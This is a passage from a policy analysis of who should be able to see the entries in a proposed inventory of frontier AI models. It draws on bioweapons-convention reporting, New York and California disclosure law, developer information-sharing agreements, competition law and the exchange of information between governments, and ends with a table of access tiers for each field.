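However, people who have access to an inventory may not read it. At a 2024 workshop for the officials who handle these reports, about 60 people answered a survey. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists doubts about the reports' completeness and accuracy, and a lack of analysis, among the system's weaknesses. The Convention's support unit is allowed only four staff for all its work. An AI inventory would need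 staff who are paid to read it.

Members still disagree about whether they have to report. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes some delegations calling for compulsory reports and others preferring to develop proper verification. Bhutan said that small states mainly lacked resources, not political will. A small AI developer could make the same complaint about a long filing. The forms have changed little since 1991, and CBW Events (2026) reports that states were still discussing how to handle proposed changes. The designers of an AI inventory should let its keeper change the fields without every participant's agreement.

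### Access rules in force

In New York, the list of large developers, the safety frameworks and the transparency reports are public, but the quarterly summaries on internal models are confidential. DIGIT can share reports of critical safety incidents with other government bodies.

A developer can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the developer must, where possible, describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule because it shows readers that something is missing. But they can't tell whether the stated reason is honest, because the developer keeps the original. DIGIT could ask to see the original text behind a random sample of redactions. If 20 of 100 redactions were unjustified, checking ten would give about a 90%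 chance of finding at least one of them.

Public-records laws offer another way to see the files, since they let anyone request documents that a government agency holds. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal models from the state's public-records law. New York's general freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other commercial information if releasing it would substantially harm a company's competitive position. California's rule gives companies more certainty, which may encourage them to write franker reports. It also exempts the harmless parts of a report, so a journalist could not use the public-records law to obtain them.

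The EU's list of systemic-risk models has an exception for trade secrets and confidential business information. A company would struggle to argue that the name of a product it sells is a trade secret. The exception is more likely to matter for a model that the company has reported before release, because the model's existence may be commercially sensitive.

### Sharing among developers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company found that its model could guide a novice through a new laboratory step, it could warn the others to test their models for the same ability. The agreement is voluntary and covers only members, and warnings between companies do not automatically reach the official.

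Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive it. This gives companies a reason to join, but a company that refuses may be the one that most needs a warning. If a danger is serious and immediate, the inventory's keeper should warn every affected developer, and apply reciprocity only to less urgent findings.

Kolt and colleagues would let rival developers see safety information but let only governments see commercial details, and they acknowledge that the two overlap. For example, a new method of controlling a model's behaviour is a safety measure that other companies should have, but it may also make the model a better product.

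Competition law sets another limit. In the United States and the EU, competitors risk breaking the law if they exchange plans about prices, output or future products, because this can help them avoid competing. Warning a competitor that a safeguard has failed is unlikely to cause legal difficulty, but telling it that a model will be delayed until March is much riskier, even if the reason is safety. The US competition authorities set a helpful precedent in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law.

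The keeper could reduce the legal risk by receiving each company's report and passing on only the technical finding, without names or release dates. But with only five or six companies at the frontier, engineers could often guess whose model the finding described.

### Sharing between governments

McKernon and colleagues want each country to have its own registry, with compatible formats so that governments can share information quickly in an emergency. The official could then ask another country's registry keeper about a model held there. The racing models give some reason for caution about this sharing, because the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues is about states. A government that learned its rival was a few weeks behind might press its own companies to cut corners.

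Governments could answer specific questions about their inventories instead of exchanging them whole. An official could ask whether any model in another country's inventory could help with a particular laboratory step. The keeper of that inventory would answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" and give her a contact at the company. She would get an answer without learning how much compute the company used or what it planned to build next. However, she would have no way to check a "no", and her question could be hazardous because it would tell another government which step had stopped someone from making a pathogen.

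A state needs a reason to answer truthfully. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. The reward for an honest inventory might be access to safety research or to the other country's warnings. This is still theory, and a country that believed it could win the race outright would have little reason to accept.

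### Access field by field

The inventory's fields differ widely in what they reveal, so no single access rule suits them all. The table shows one way to divide the inventory. "Home government" means the officials who keep the inventory, and "vetted researchers" means outside experts who have the right knowledge, can keep the material secure and have no significant business with the developers.

| Field | Who sees all of it | What everybody else sees |
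|---|---|---|
| Developers, released models, versions and release dates | Everybody | The same |
| Emergency contacts | Home government, and foreign keepers when they need them | A general address |
| Size, architecture and training compute | Home government | A range for size and compute, and most details after two years |
| Sources and filtering of training data | Home government and vetted researchers | The summary that the law already requires |
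| Amount of hazardous data | Home government and a few vetted researchers | Whether the developer has scanned for it |
| Conclusions about dangerous capabilities, with coverage | Everybody, except for little-known biological tools | For those tools, totals without names |
| Full test reports | Home government and vetted researchers | The date, the tester and a plain summary; other developers also get warnings |
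| Location and security of the weights | A few named officials | Whether an outside auditor has checked the security |
| Unreleased models, planned training runs and forecasts | A few named officials | Nothing until release |
| Incidents | Home government and affected developers | Anonymised reports, with names once it is safe |

If the keeper restricts a field, it should do so for every model, whatever the answer. If developers could hide only alarming test results, a thief could find the dangerous models by looking for hidden results.

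Publishing conclusions about capabilities helps would-be attackers choose which chatbot to try. This risk is fairly small for the leading models, because their developers already publish similar conclusions. Publishing would also let buyers, journalists and legislators compare models' capabilities, which they can't easily do today. It would be harder to justify if a model had a serious capability that its developer couldn't yet guard against, so the keeper of the inventory should be able to delay an entry for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

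Access tiers can't protect an inventory from the government that keeps it. A list of the models best at finding software flaws would be as useful to an intelligence agency planning an attack as to a safety office. A law could forbid the office to share the list, but the public would struggle to check whether the office complied. Vetted researchers could report whether the restricted entries seemed sound, though the government would probably choose the researchers.

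The model the official is worried about may also belong to a company in a country that has no inventory or won't answer her. If the company sells the model in her country, her government can require a filing as a condition of sale. If the company doesn't sell it there, she will have to rely on what outsiders can learn by testing the model.
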